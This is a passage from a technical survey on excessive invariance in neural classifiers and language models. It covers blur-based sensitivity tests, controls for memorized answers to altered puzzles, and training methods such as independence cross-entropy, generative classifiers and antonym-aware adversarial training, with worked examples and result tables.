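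### Answers that stay the same when the evidence is gone

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, removes the visual evidence for an answer instead of changing the answer. Software finds the object that the question mentions and blurs that region. The *Visual Sensitivity Index* then compares the model's probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) before and after the blur:

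$$\text{VSI} = \sum_t p(t) \ln \frac{p(t)}{p_{\text{blurred}}(t)}$$

If the model assigns 90% to "yes" and 10% to "no" before the blur, and 80% and 20% after it, the index is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.2)$, or about 0.04. Zhang counts a sample as insensitive below 0.05, so this sample would count as insensitive even though the model's confidence in "yes" fell by ten percentage points.

Across six open models and three benchmarks, 40% to 97% of samples were insensitive. The models still use their images. In a check of Qwen3-VL-8B on 200 samples, 6% were insensitive when the whole image was blurred, compared with about 42% when just the relevant region was blurred.

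An insensitive answer is not necessarily an invariance error, because blurring an object doesn't change what it is, and the rest of the picture may still justify the answer. On POPE, which tests whether models claim to see objects that aren't there, Qwen3-VL was wrong on 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of samples and on none of the most sensitive fifth. On another benchmark, MMVP, it was wrong on 15% of the least sensitive fifth and 25% of the most sensitive fifth. The index is therefore better for finding items worth altering than for counting errors.

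### Separating the possible causes

An old answer can come back for several reasons, and each needs its own control.

| Possible cause | Control | Result that supports this cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain difficulty | An equally hard problem in an unfamiliar setting | The model fails this too |
| Memorized answer | Ask the model to continue the original text word for word | Items it can recite are the ones it gets wrong after the edit |
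| Strong expectation | Remove the cues that make the picture familiar, but keep the changed part | The model now gives the new answer |
| Weak visual encoding | Train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the new answer from the encoder's output | The probe fails |
| Assumed typing mistake | Tell the model to take the problem literally | The model now gives the new answer |

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) has the best control for difficulty. It starts from a puzzle about whether 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons can all become the same colour. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both take the third colour. They can never all match, because each meeting changes the difference between the numbers of any two colours by 0 or 3, and no starting difference is a multiple of 3. With 15 purple chameleons instead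 of 13, the puzzle becomes trivial, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and all end up maroon.

Malek and colleagues then retold the easy version as a story about football fans who switch teams when they meet. They did this for 64 puzzles, and every model they tested did better on the retold version than on the one that resembled the famous puzzle. Difficulty therefore can't explain all the errors. In MATH-Perturb the hard edits are harder than the original problems, so the main drop in accuracy reflects both difficulty and resemblance to the original. The simple edits, which also change the answer, are a partial control. The model o1-mini scored 95.0% on them, and none of its 14 errors repeated the original answer.

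Newly written problems are a less reliable control because it is hard to make them as difficult as the existing ones. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2026) compared existing Chinese riddles with new ones, and leading Chinese models scored 23.6 points lower on the new ones. The models also wrote 40.6% more text for the new riddles, which could mean that those riddles were harder.

To test for memorization, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles nearly word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version. This is good evidence that memorization contributes to the errors, though well-known riddles also create the strongest expectations. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) makes the same distinction for altered linguistics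 puzzles, where an answer that contradicts the new text may come from a memorized solution, from patterns in better-known languages, or from both.

It is useful to test a model on a paraphrase of the original item as well as on the altered item. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains that a model that solves the problem should change its answer for the altered item but not for the paraphrase, while one that recalls the answer may do the reverse.

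Removing the background from the pictures raised average accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14% and cut the bias rate from 75.70% to 35.12%. The counted parts were still there, so familiar surroundings must have caused many of the errors. But accuracy stayed low, and the models also did badly on the invented grids, which they can't have memorized. Over half of their errors there followed the pattern of the surrounding cells. Some of the remaining errors probably came from an inability to count. Perfect scores on the unaltered pictures don't rule this out, because a model can answer that a puma has four legs without counting them.

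Embedding collisions like those described earlier don't seem to explain the errors on the animals. Probes on the vision encoders identified the number of legs with 95.26% accuracy, so the encoders had kept that information. For the five main models, the evidence is indirect because outsiders can't access their internal activations.

Zhang's probe is weaker evidence for the same view. On 83 insensitive samples, it distinguished blurred from clean images with 72% to 79% accuracy, while the models' top answer changed on only 2% to 11%. However, guessing would be right half the time, and detecting blur doesn't require identifying the blurred object.

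Finally, a model may treat an altered problem as a mistyped version of a famous one. Yan and colleagues added an instruction saying that the problems were correct and should be read literally. This raised o1's score on altered problems from 29.9% to 41.0%, but the average drop between original and altered problems across models shrank only from 52 to 47 points. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 81.9% to 44.4%. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes an error that such an instruction might prevent. Given a version of Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle in which the rabbits are permanently infertile, a reasoning model rejected that condition as too trivial, treated the infertility as temporary and calculated the usual growth.

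### How far the classifier definition carries over

The 2020 definition requires that the model get the original input right. The familiar pictures meet this condition, since all five models scored 100% on the unaltered versions. For the text problems, the tester should score only pairs in which the model solved the original. Average scores give only a lower limit on the share of pairs in which the model got the original right and the altered version wrong. For o1 on RoR-Bench, that limit is 56%.

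The definition also requires the model to give the same label before and after the change, so free-text answers need a rule for when two count as the same. Huang and colleagues used software that recognizes equivalent mathematical expressions. Fascendini and colleagues used a language model as judge, and it agreed closely with a person who scored 240 of the responses. A model's answer can also vary between attempts, so the result for an item should be a rate over repeated runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved the altered seating problem in 10 of 20 attempts.

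Next, the altered item must have a valid new answer. "They never meet" answers the question about the cars, but other items have no solution, and the tester should report these separately, like images that show no valid class. RoR-Bench's text problems include 32 without a solution. In April 2025, o1 handled 13.75% of these correctly and DeepSeek-R1 3.13%. Leaving out the unsolvable problems raises o1's score on altered problems only to about 34%, so they don't explain the drop. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, found the same weakness in four models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models usually noticed when essential information was missing but tended to calculate an answer when the premise was impossible.

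The last condition, a maximum distance, has no real counterpart in these tests. "As few changes as possible" is an instruction to annotators, so the results can't refute a claim of robustness within a fixed radius. Golsefid measures the size of an edit as

$$1 - \frac{2M}{T}$$

where $M$ is the number of matching characters and $T$ the combined length of the two texts. Changing "Friday" to "Monday" in the cowboy riddle replaces 3 of 104 characters and scores about 0.03. A limit on this score would make different sets of edits easier to compare, though the score is as poor a guide to meaning as the number of changed words.

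## Training so that no class information is left unused

Most classifiers learn by minimizing *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. In 2018, Jacobsen and colleagues blamed this loss for excessive invariance. The loss becomes small once the model finds any features that predict the training labels. Using the remaining features then barely lowers it further, even if people rely on those features. They proposed a loss that also penalizes class information the model leaves unused.

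### Why training stops at the first sufficient feature

Suppose a digit classifier has found one reliable clue and gives the correct label a probability of 99.9%. The gradient at the correct logit is the probability minus 1, so its size is 0.001, compared with 0.5 when the probability was 50%. The network therefore has to learn everything else about the image from a signal 500 times weaker.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates this with points in two dimensions. When a small shift in the training points made the horizontal coordinate enough to separate the classes, the network did not use the vertical one. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimizer did not change this.

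The same thing happens with pictures. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) joined an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, so that a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, but the networks used only the digit. Newer designs do this too. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026), a small vision transformer scored 99.85% on such pictures. Its accuracy was unchanged with random photographs but fell to 48.05% with random digits.

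### Counting information about the label

*Mutual information*, written $I(y; z)$, is the amount by which knowing $z$ reduces uncertainty about the label $y$. With two equally common classes, the uncertainty is 1 bit before $z$ is known. The mutual information is then 1 bit if $z$ identifies the class and 0 if $z$ is unrelated to it.

In a toy dataset, every image has a shape $s$ and a code $c$, such as a marked pixel. Both are +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and people identify the class by the shape. Later, someone sets the code at random.

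| Known quantity | Information about the label in training | After the code becomes random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code $c$ | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Shape $s$ | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Both | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Difference $s - c$ | 0 bits | 0.5 bits |

In training, the code and the shape are redundant, so together they give no more information than either alone. Their difference is always 0. When the code is random, the difference is +2 or −2 in half of the images, which reveals the class of those images.

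The invertible network described earlier preserves everything in the image $x$, divided between the logits $z_s$ and the nuisance variables $z_n$. The chain rule of mutual information splits the label information between them in two ways:

$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n \mid z_s) = I(y;z_n) + I(y;z_s \mid z_n)$$

The bar means "given that we already know". Suppose the network uses the code as its class score and leaves the shape in the nuisance variables. The first split is 1 + 0, which looks ideal because the score contains all the label information. The second split is also 1 + 0, but its 1 is the label information in the nuisance variables, which the classifier ignores.

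Cross-entropy is meant to raise $I(y;z_s)$, the information the logits $z_s$ carry about the class $y$, but this is already at its maximum. Jacobsen and colleagues also lower $I(y;z_n)$, the class information in the nuisance variables $z_n$. Since the sum $I(y;z_n) + I(y;z_s \mid z_n)$ is fixed, reducing the first term to 0 raises the second to 1 bit, so the logits must contain class information that the nuisance variables lack.

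### Independence cross-entropy

Mutual information is hard to compute for hundreds of variables, so the method estimates it with an adversary. This is a second classifier that learns to predict the label from the nuisance variables. With $\theta$ for the network's weights and $\psi$ for the adversary's, *independence cross-entropy* is

$$\min_\theta \max_\psi \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid z_s) + \log q_\psi(y \mid z_n)\big]$$

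The first term is the ordinary loss on the logits. The second is the log-probability that the adversary assigns to the correct label. The adversary is trained to raise this second term, and the network is trained to lower it by removing class information from the nuisance variables.

In practice, Jacobsen and colleagues added a likelihood term to stabilize training and help separate the logits from the nuisance variables:

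$$-\log p(z_n) - \log \lvert \det J(x) \rvert$$

Under $p$, the nuisance variables are independent and normally distributed, with learned means and variances. The determinant measures how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around $x$. Without the determinant, the network could get a high likelihood just by shrinking all its nuisance variables.

A training step with an adversary of this kind usually goes as follows:

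1. Run a batch of images through the network and separate the logits from the nuisance variables.
2. Hold the network fixed and update the adversary so that it predicts the labels better from the nuisance variables.
3. Hold the adversary fixed and update the network on all the terms together.

After training, only the logits matter for classification, so the adversary is no longer needed.

The adversary's success puts a lower bound on the unused information:

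$$I(y;z_n) \ge H(y) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q_\psi(y \mid z_n)\big]$$

For ten equally common digits, the initial uncertainty $H(y)$ is 3.32 bits. If the adversary always assigns 90% probability to the correct digit, the nuisance variables must contain at least 3.17 bits of information about the digit. If it always assigns 10%, the lower bound is zero, either because the information is gone or because the adversary is too weak to find it.

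This also explains why such training can be unstable. The network can lower the second term further by making the adversary confidently wrong. But if the adversary is consistently wrong, its input still contains class information. The adversary can then recover by relearning which pattern corresponds to which digit, and the network has to change the pattern again.

### The theorem and two ways around it

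The paper's theorem concerns data that have changed since training, for example because a code has disappeared. Write $I'$ for mutual information on the changed data. Suppose training succeeded, so that $I(y;z_n) = 0$. The theorem also needs two assumptions about the change:

$$I'(y;z_n) \le I(y;z_n), \qquad I'(y;z_s \mid z_n) \le I'(y;z_s)$$

The first is that the nuisance variables don't become more informative about the label. The second is that there is no synergy, meaning that the logits don't reveal more about the label to someone who also knows the nuisance variables. The conclusion is that $I'(y;z_s) = I'(y;x)$, so the logits still contain all the label information in the image.

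By the first assumption, $I'(y;z_n)$ is also 0, so the chain rule gives $I'(y;x) = I'(y;z_s \mid z_n)$. By the second assumption, this is at most $I'(y;z_s)$. The logits can't contain more information about $y$ than the whole image does, so $I'(y;x) = I'(y;z_s)$.

The assumptions can fail even in the toy dataset. Consider a network with

$$z_s = c, \qquad z_n = s - c$$

The network is invertible, since adding its two outputs gives back the shape. In training it classifies perfectly, and its nuisance variable is always 0, so no adversary can learn anything from that variable. Metameric sampling wouldn't detect a problem either, because giving one training image another's nuisance variable changes nothing. But the network classifies by the code alone. When the code becomes random, the score contains no information about the label, and the nuisance variable's information about the label rises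 from 0 to 0.5 bits, which violates the first assumption. The second assumption fails too, because the score adds 0.5 bits about the label when the nuisance variable is known and 0 bits when it isn't.

The standard building blocks of an invertible network can easily compute such a difference. With real digits, they could subtract the average shape of the digit that the code indicates. Randomizing a planted feature therefore doesn't guarantee that the theorem's assumptions hold, because they also depend on how the network uses that feature.

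The other gap is that information in the logits need not affect the final label. Suppose the logit for class +1 is $2c$, the logit for class −1 is $-s$, and the nuisance variables contain only unrelated style. An image of class +1 has logits of 2 and −1, and an image of class −1 has logits of −2 and 1, so both get the right label. Changing the first image's shape but not its code makes the logits 2 and 1. The second logit has changed with the shape, but the label is still +1. This is an invariance-based adversarial example under the 2020 definition, although the theorem's conclusion holds.

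### Tests on MNIST

On ordinary MNIST, Jacobsen and colleagues compared the two losses in the same invertible network. With the new loss, metameric sampling changed only a digit's style and no longer turned one digit into another. A classifier trained on the nuisance variables now performed poorly. Test error on unaltered digits stayed about the same.

The nuisance classifier may perform poorly even when the class information is still there, because the information is in a form that is hard to read. The metamers would reveal that. Neither the classifier nor the metamers would detect the network that stores the difference between shape and code, so a tester also needs images in which the usual relationship between features has changed.

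Jacobsen and colleagues built *shiftMNIST* for this purpose. One version adds a single pixel to each training digit, at a location that reveals the class, and leaves the pixel out at test time. The other gives each class its own type of background texture in training and pairs digits with textures at random at test time. The table gives the test errors. Random guessing would produce an error of about 90%.

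| Network and loss | Binary code | Textures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.80% | 87.83% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.09% | 73.71% |
| Invertible network, new loss | 34.73% | 59.99% |

The best result on the binary code is an error 39 percentage points below the ResNet's. Changing the architecture lowered the error by 16.7 points, and changing the loss lowered it by another 22.4. On textures, the architecture lowered it by 14.1 points and the loss by 13.7. The loss therefore accounts for a little over half of the improvement on the binary code and about half on textures. The comparison adds the adversary and the likelihood term at the same time, so it doesn't separate their effects.

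The improved model's errors are still high. When one pixel is missing, it misclassifies 34.73% of digits, even though this kind of network gets almost every ordinary digit right. With textures, it gets three digits in five wrong.

These are sensitivity errors, although they occur because the model does not use the digit's shape. To measure invariance directly, a tester could keep the pixel that means 3, replace the digit with a 5, and count how often the model still predicts 3.

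There is also little evidence of how well the method works on larger images. It needs an invertible network, so it can't simply be added to a ResNet. The number of nuisance variables also grows with the size of the image. For ImageNet, the adversary would have to search 149,528 of them for class information, and training would not penalize any it missed.

### Rebuilding the features from the logits

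Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022), in *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, keep the basic idea but don't need an invertible network or an adversary. With $f(x)$ for the activations before the last layer and $W$ for the last layer's weights, they penalize

$$\lVert f(x) - T(W^\top f(x)) \rVert$$

where $T$ is a learned function that tries to rebuild the activations from the logits. If the last layer ignores a feature, $T$ can't rebuild it and the penalty is high.

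Their explanation for the ignored features is that networks store many copies of simple ones. In a network trained on coloured digits, 26 of the 32 activations before the last layer followed the colour and 4 followed the shape. The last layer tends towards the *maximum-margin* solution, which separates the classes by the widest gap for a given size of weights. If one feature appears nine times and an equally useful one appears once, that solution weights all ten equally, so the repeated feature gets 90% of the total weight. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) argues that this can't be the whole explanation, since simple features can dominate even when the margin is controlled.

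The method first trains the whole network in the ordinary way, then retrains the last layer with the penalty, and finally freezes the last layer and trains the earlier layers further. Without this freeze, the earlier layers could satisfy the penalty by producing copies of one simple feature, which are easy to rebuild.

Addepalli and colleagues tested this on a ten-class version of the joined digits and photographs. They replaced the digit's features with an average and measured how well the model could classify by the photograph.

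| Training | Accuracy from the photograph |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 51.92% |
| Penalty on the last layer | 59.13% |
| All three stages | 68.12% |
| Only the photograph informative in training | 88.53% |

The method closed about 44% of the gap between ordinary training and the last row. On DomainBed, a set of benchmarks that test models on kinds of pictures absent from their training data, it raised average accuracy from 63.3% to 66.8%. The gain was 8 points on one of the five datasets and almost zero on another.

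This penalty is easier to use than independence cross-entropy, but it gives weaker protection. It applies only to features that reach the last layer, so if an earlier layer has discarded the strokes that separate a 5 from a 3, rebuilding that layer's output will not recover them.

### Modelling the whole image

A *generative classifier* avoids the original problem by learning what images of each class look like, $p(x \mid y)$, instead of learning which class is most likely for each image. To classify an image, it multiplies the image's probability under each class by how common that class is, and picks the class with the highest result. Modeling $p(x \mid y)$ well requires accounting for the entire image, so the model can't rely on a single feature that is enough to identify the class.

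In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained generative classifiers on five benchmarks with misleading features. In Waterbirds, for instance, most water birds appear in front of water, and the test measures how well a model classifies the exceptions. The figures are each model's accuracy on its worst group, except for Camelyon, where they are its accuracy on images from a new hospital.

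| Benchmark | Cross-entropy | Best other remedy tested | Generative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

Their measurements on CivilComments also support the 2018 diagnosis. The ordinary classifier's gradients soon vanished on typical examples, while the generative model's gradients stayed about the same size. Adding a model of the text to an ordinary classifier didn't help. Worst-group accuracy was 35.7% for the ordinary classifier, 35.4% with the addition and 61.4% for the generative model, all with the same architecture. The comparisons on images were less closely matched, because the generative model had 395 million parameters and the ResNet-50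 had 26 million, although larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds.

These methods have substantial drawbacks. Accuracy on ordinary CivilComments data fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. The image classifiers have to evaluate every class separately, with several noisy copies of the picture each time, and Li and colleagues call this amount of computation impractical. In a simulation, the generative method also lost its advantage when the feature that determines the label became noisier.

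### When the training data can't settle the question

In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) knows of no generic solution to this problem. His methods for making networks learn more varied features helped on images but did not clearly improve on ordinary ensembles in language modelling.

Part of the difficulty is that when a code and a shape always agree in training, the data don't show which one determines the label, as with the two matching bits of Gourdeau and colleagues. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, argue that doing well on changed data requires further information, such as several training environments or counterfactual examples. Their method first trains a varied set of models and uses that information only to choose between them. A loss can make a model use both features, but when a digit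 0 appears beside a truck, someone still has to specify which half determines the label.

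## Training on examples whose labels change

When two features always predict the same label in the training data, extra examples can show which one determines it. Examples in which the marked pixel changes but the label doesn't show that the pixel is irrelevant, and examples in which the shape and label change together show that the shape matters. The remedies below add one or both kinds of example, or relax the requirement that the classifier keep the original label where that label may no longer be correct.

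### Adding changes known to be harmless

*Data augmentation* adds altered copies of training images that keep their labels. Tramèr and colleagues combined it with adversarial training on MNIST. For each digit, training went as follows:

1. Draw ten random combinations of a small rotation and a small shift.
2. Run a 40-step L-infinity attack on each of the ten rotated and shifted copies.
3. Train on the attacked copy that raises the loss most, with the original label.

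This takes 400 attack steps per digit instead of 40. For radii of 0.25 and above, training converged only if the radius started at 0.2 and grew by 0.05 every five epochs.

The artificial task with an overly robust feature shows why this might help. At a radius of 0.6, ordinary adversarial training favours the misleading feature $x_2$ over $x_1$, which determines the true label. If augmentation randomises every feature except $x_1$, no rule can score above 50% at that radius. The model no longer has a misleading feature to learn, and the tester can tell from the low score that the radius is too large.

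Augmentation also helps in this task at radii that preserve labels. The linear model trained at a radius of 0.2 gave some weight to $x_2$, so its prediction stayed the same when the label changed at a distance of 0.6. When $x_2$ is random, the same training puts all the weight on $x_1$, and the prediction changes with the label.

On MNIST, as expected, robust accuracy became harder to achieve with augmentation as the radius grew, and the networks agreed with people more often on digits whose labels had changed at a radius of 0.4. But networks trained with large radii still did worse than an undefended network.

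A likely reason is that rotations and shifts leave many overly robust features intact. For example, the number of bright pixels, which helps predict an 8, hardly changes when the 8 moves or turns. Varying stroke thickness would disrupt that feature, but someone has to think of each such feature in advance.

### Adding altered digits with their new labels

Rauter and colleagues tried the most direct remedy, training on digits whose labels change when they are altered, with the labels people give them. They used the 500 automatically altered digits that ten people had labelled. The labelling would cost about $120 at the rates Reznik and colleagues paid.

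They then compared two ways of using these images. In consecutive training, they retrained a finished network on the 500 images. In simultaneous training, each step combined 1,000 newly attacked digits, which kept their original labels, with the same 500 altered digits and their human labels. All the attacks used an L-infinity radius of 0.3.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Agreement with people on altered digits |
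| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Normal, then altered digits | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Adversarial, then altered digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Retraining an adversarially trained network on the altered digits raised its agreement with people by 9 points but lowered its robust accuracy by 37 points. Training on the altered digits and adversarial examples together did better on both measures, raising agreement by 13 points and lowering robust accuracy by 10.

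None of these networks matched the 80.0% agreement of the normally trained one. Even that network didn't improve after retraining on the 500 images. They may be too few, and the test used 100 hand-made images, which can differ from the automated ones in style. The small test set also makes the gains uncertain. A difference of 13 points is only about twice the standard error for two independent samples of 100. (A score of 57.9% isn't possible on exactly 100 images, so the published figures must involve some averaging or a different count.)

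The two halves of the training can also conflict. If an altered digit lies within 0.3 of its source but people read it as a new digit, the adversarial half trains the classifier to give that image the old label, while the other half trains it to give the new one. A smaller radius around that source would remove the conflict, but Rauter and colleagues left other radii to future work.

Human labels were essential. When Rauter and colleagues used the search algorithm's labels instead, the normally trained network's accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%. The adversarially trained network still classified 92.0% of ordinary digits correctly, but its robust accuracy fell to 17.4% and its agreement with people to 28.0%.

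Simultaneous training was also unstable. After 923 steps the network had a robust accuracy of 87% and an agreement of 76%, both better than at the end of training. Finding such a stopping point requires a separate set of labelled images, because picking the best step from the test scores overstates the result.

The researchers calculated that simultaneous training gives the highest combined score if between 43% and 90% of the attacks the model faces are invariance-based. Adversarial training alone does better below that range, and normal training does better above it.

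### Softening the label at large radii

People can't label every attacked picture used to train a network. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) introduced Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, which uses automatic estimates in place of human labels. The method targets attacks on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 16/255, some of which change what people see. For example, an attacked frog can look partly like a deer, but standard training still labels it "frog".

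The radius starts at 4/255 and grows during training. The method uses ordinary adversarial training until the radius reaches 12/255, three quarters of the way through training. It then alternates between two kinds of step.

The first kind is for attacks that may change the label. It attacks the picture $x$ at a reference radius of at least 16/255 to get a perturbation $\hat\delta$, and then cuts this back to the current radius to get $\tilde\delta$. The network's output for $x + \tilde\delta$ should match a mixture of two of its own predictions:

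$$\alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha) f(x + \hat\delta)$$

Suppose the network gives the original picture 90% frog and 5% deer, and the strongly attacked version 30% frog and 60% deer. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the target is 78% frog and 16% deer.

The second kind of step uses attacks that should preserve the label, which are perturbations that raise the classification loss but keep LPIPS, the automatic estimate of visible difference, low. The network should give the same output for the perturbed input as for the original. The usual version of LPIPS didn't distinguish the two kinds of attack, so Addepalli and colleagues computed it with the robust network, using a running average of its weights.

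The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against a strong gradient-based attack. AWP is an adversarial training method that also perturbs the network's weights, and the new method builds on it.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard adversarial, radius 8/255 | 81.12% | 49.03% | 15.77% |
| Standard adversarial, radius 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.66% | 26.73% |
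| AWP, radius 8/255 | 80.47% | 50.06% | 19.66% |
| AWP, radius 16/255 | 71.63% | 40.85% | 15.92% |
| New method | 80.24% | 51.40% | 22.73% |
| New method without the mixture and LPIPS | 77.16% | 50.49% | 24.93% |

Doubling the radius of standard adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by 16 points, and the new method avoids most of this loss. Training with the new method took a little over seven hours on one graphics card, no longer than with AWP.

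The last two rows are the most informative about invariance. The mixture and LPIPS together raised ordinary accuracy by 3 points and lowered robust accuracy at 16/255 by 2 points. The drop could mean that the network now changes its prediction in some cases where the true label changes, which robust accuracy counts as errors, or that attacks fool the network more often. Robust accuracy also fell by 0.9 points against Square, an attack that searches at random instead of following gradients and seldom changes what people see, so some of the lost robustness seems to be real. A panel would have to label the attacked pictures to determine what caused the rest of the drop.

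Addepalli and colleagues offer indirect evidence that the method handles label-preserving attacks better. In the examples they inspected, high-contrast pictures kept their label at larger radii than low-contrast ones, and the method's advantage over AWP was greatest on high-contrast pictures. Contrast is also easy to measure, so testers could use it as a rough initial guide when setting a radius for each picture.

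The method has a basic weakness as a remedy for excessive invariance, because it uses the network's own predictions as a substitute for human labels. If the network already classifies the strongly attacked picture as a frog, both halves of the mixture favour "frog" and nothing corrects the error. Even in the example above, where the network predicts "deer", "frog" still has the most weight in the mixture unless $\alpha$ is below about 0.26, and $\alpha$ rises during training. The method also assumes that changes up to 12/255 are imperceptible, although changes within 8/255 are enough to make the original label wrong for some CIFAR-10 pictures.

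### Helper examples beyond the ball

In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) found that adversarial training moves the decision boundary needlessly far from the data in some directions. Their method, Helper-based Adversarial Training, adds training examples outside the perturbation ball to keep the boundary from moving as far.

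If $\delta$ is the perturbation that an attack finds for $x$, the helper example is $x + 2\delta$, twice as far away in the same direction. Its label $\tilde y$ is the one that a separate, normally trained network gives to $x + \delta$. The loss has three terms:

$$\text{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta\, \text{KL}\big(f(x) \,\Vert\, f(x+\delta)\big) + \gamma\, \text{CE}(f(x+2\delta), \tilde y)$$

CE is cross-entropy, and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The third term is new, and the first two come from TRADES, a common adversarial training method that balances ordinary accuracy against consistent predictions within the ball.

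On the number line where "low" becomes "high" at 5, a model might train on a low example at 4 and a high one at 7, with a radius of 0.5. TRADES alone lets the model switch from "low" to "high" anywhere between 4.5 and 6.5. If it switches at 6.5, it makes invariance errors on inputs from 5 to 6.5.

Now suppose the normally trained model switches too early, at 4.3. The attack moves 4 to 4.5, which this model classifies as "high", so the helper example is 5 with the label "high". The robust model must switch between 4.5 and 5, which removes the invariance errors.

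The helper label can also be wrong. A training example at 3.9 would give a helper at 4.9 labelled "high", although the true label there is "low". With images, an attack at 8/255 puts the helper up to 16/255 away, where people would often still see the original object. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli describe these examples as wrongly labelled. The method therefore trains the network to make some sensitivity errors outside the ball in order to keep the boundary close. If the normally trained network still classifies the attacked example correctly, the helper gets the original label and pushes the boundary further out.

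Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report a notable gain in ordinary accuracy with no loss of robustness. An outside comparison was less favourable. Yang, Kong and Kim (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, averaged three runs of each method with a large network:

| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy: TRADES | Ordinary accuracy: with helpers | Robust accuracy: TRADES | Robust accuracy: with helpers |
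| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.86% | 86.98% | 54.31% | 54.63% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.23% | 60.42% | 29.07% | 29.42% |

Helper examples raised ordinary accuracy by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 but lowered it by 1.8 points on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The researchers who measured this were promoting a competing method, so they may have tuned this one less carefully. Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, report that adding helper examples to several other adversarial training methods raised ordinary accuracy without lowering robust accuracy.

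None of these figures measures invariance errors. A boundary closer to the data should in principle reduce these errors, but only a test on images whose labels have changed can confirm it. More recent work hasn't measured them either. *HALO* (2025), a method for detecting inputs unlike the training data, still describes the benefit of helper examples in terms of ordinary and robust accuracy.

### Pulling paraphrases together and pushing antonyms apart

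Label-changing examples are easier to produce for text, because a program can generate them by swapping words for their antonyms from a dictionary. Chen and colleagues did this in *Balanced Adversarial Training* to address the finding that training on synonyms can make models miss the changes in meaning that antonyms cause.

For each input $x$, the method makes a version $x_s$ by swapping in synonyms and a version $x_a$ by swapping in an antonym. It then uses a *contrastive* loss, which pulls the model's internal representations of $x$ and $x_s$ together and pushes those of $x$ and $x_a$ apart. With $d$ for the distance between two representations, the pairwise form adds this to the ordinary classification loss:

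$$\alpha\, d(x, x_s) + \beta \max\big(0,\, m - d(x, x_a)\big)$$

The margin $m$ is the distance beyond which the antonym version no longer adds to the loss. Chen and colleagues used a distance based on cosine similarity that runs from 0 to 1, and found that $m = 1$ worked best. For BERT on MNLI, the best weights were $\alpha = 1.0$ and $\beta = 1.2$.

Take the question "What's the difference between analog and digital system?", which the model has to compare with a second question. The synonym version says "digitized" instead of "digital", and the antonym version says "sameness" instead of "difference". Suppose that their distances from the original are 0.10 and 0.05, so the question with the opposite meaning is the closer one. The extra loss is

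$$1.0 \times 0.10 + 1.2 \times (1 - 0.05) = 1.24$$

If training changes the distances to 0.05 and 0.80, the loss falls to $0.05 + 1.2 \times 0.20 = 0.29$.

A second form of the loss compares the two distances directly:

$$\lambda \max\big(0,\, d(x, x_s) + m - d(x, x_a)\big)$$

In the example, with $\lambda = 1$, it falls from 1.05 to 0.25. Chen and colleagues present this triplet form as a separate approach, but at a margin of 1 it equals the pairwise form with equal weights, because neither maximum changes the value inside it. The triplet form generally did better against antonyms, which may be due to the choice of weights or to chance.

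The table gives the success rates of both attacks, using the triplet form. Lower is better.

| Task, model | Antonym attack: ordinary training | Antonym attack: balanced | Synonym attack: ordinary training | Synonym attack: SAFER | Synonym attack: balanced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI, BERT | 57% | 34% | 37% | 11% | 26% |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | 56% | 33% | 31% | 10% | 28% |
| QQP, BERT | 45% | 16% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
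| QQP, RoBERTa | 41% | 13% | 19% | 5% | 17% |
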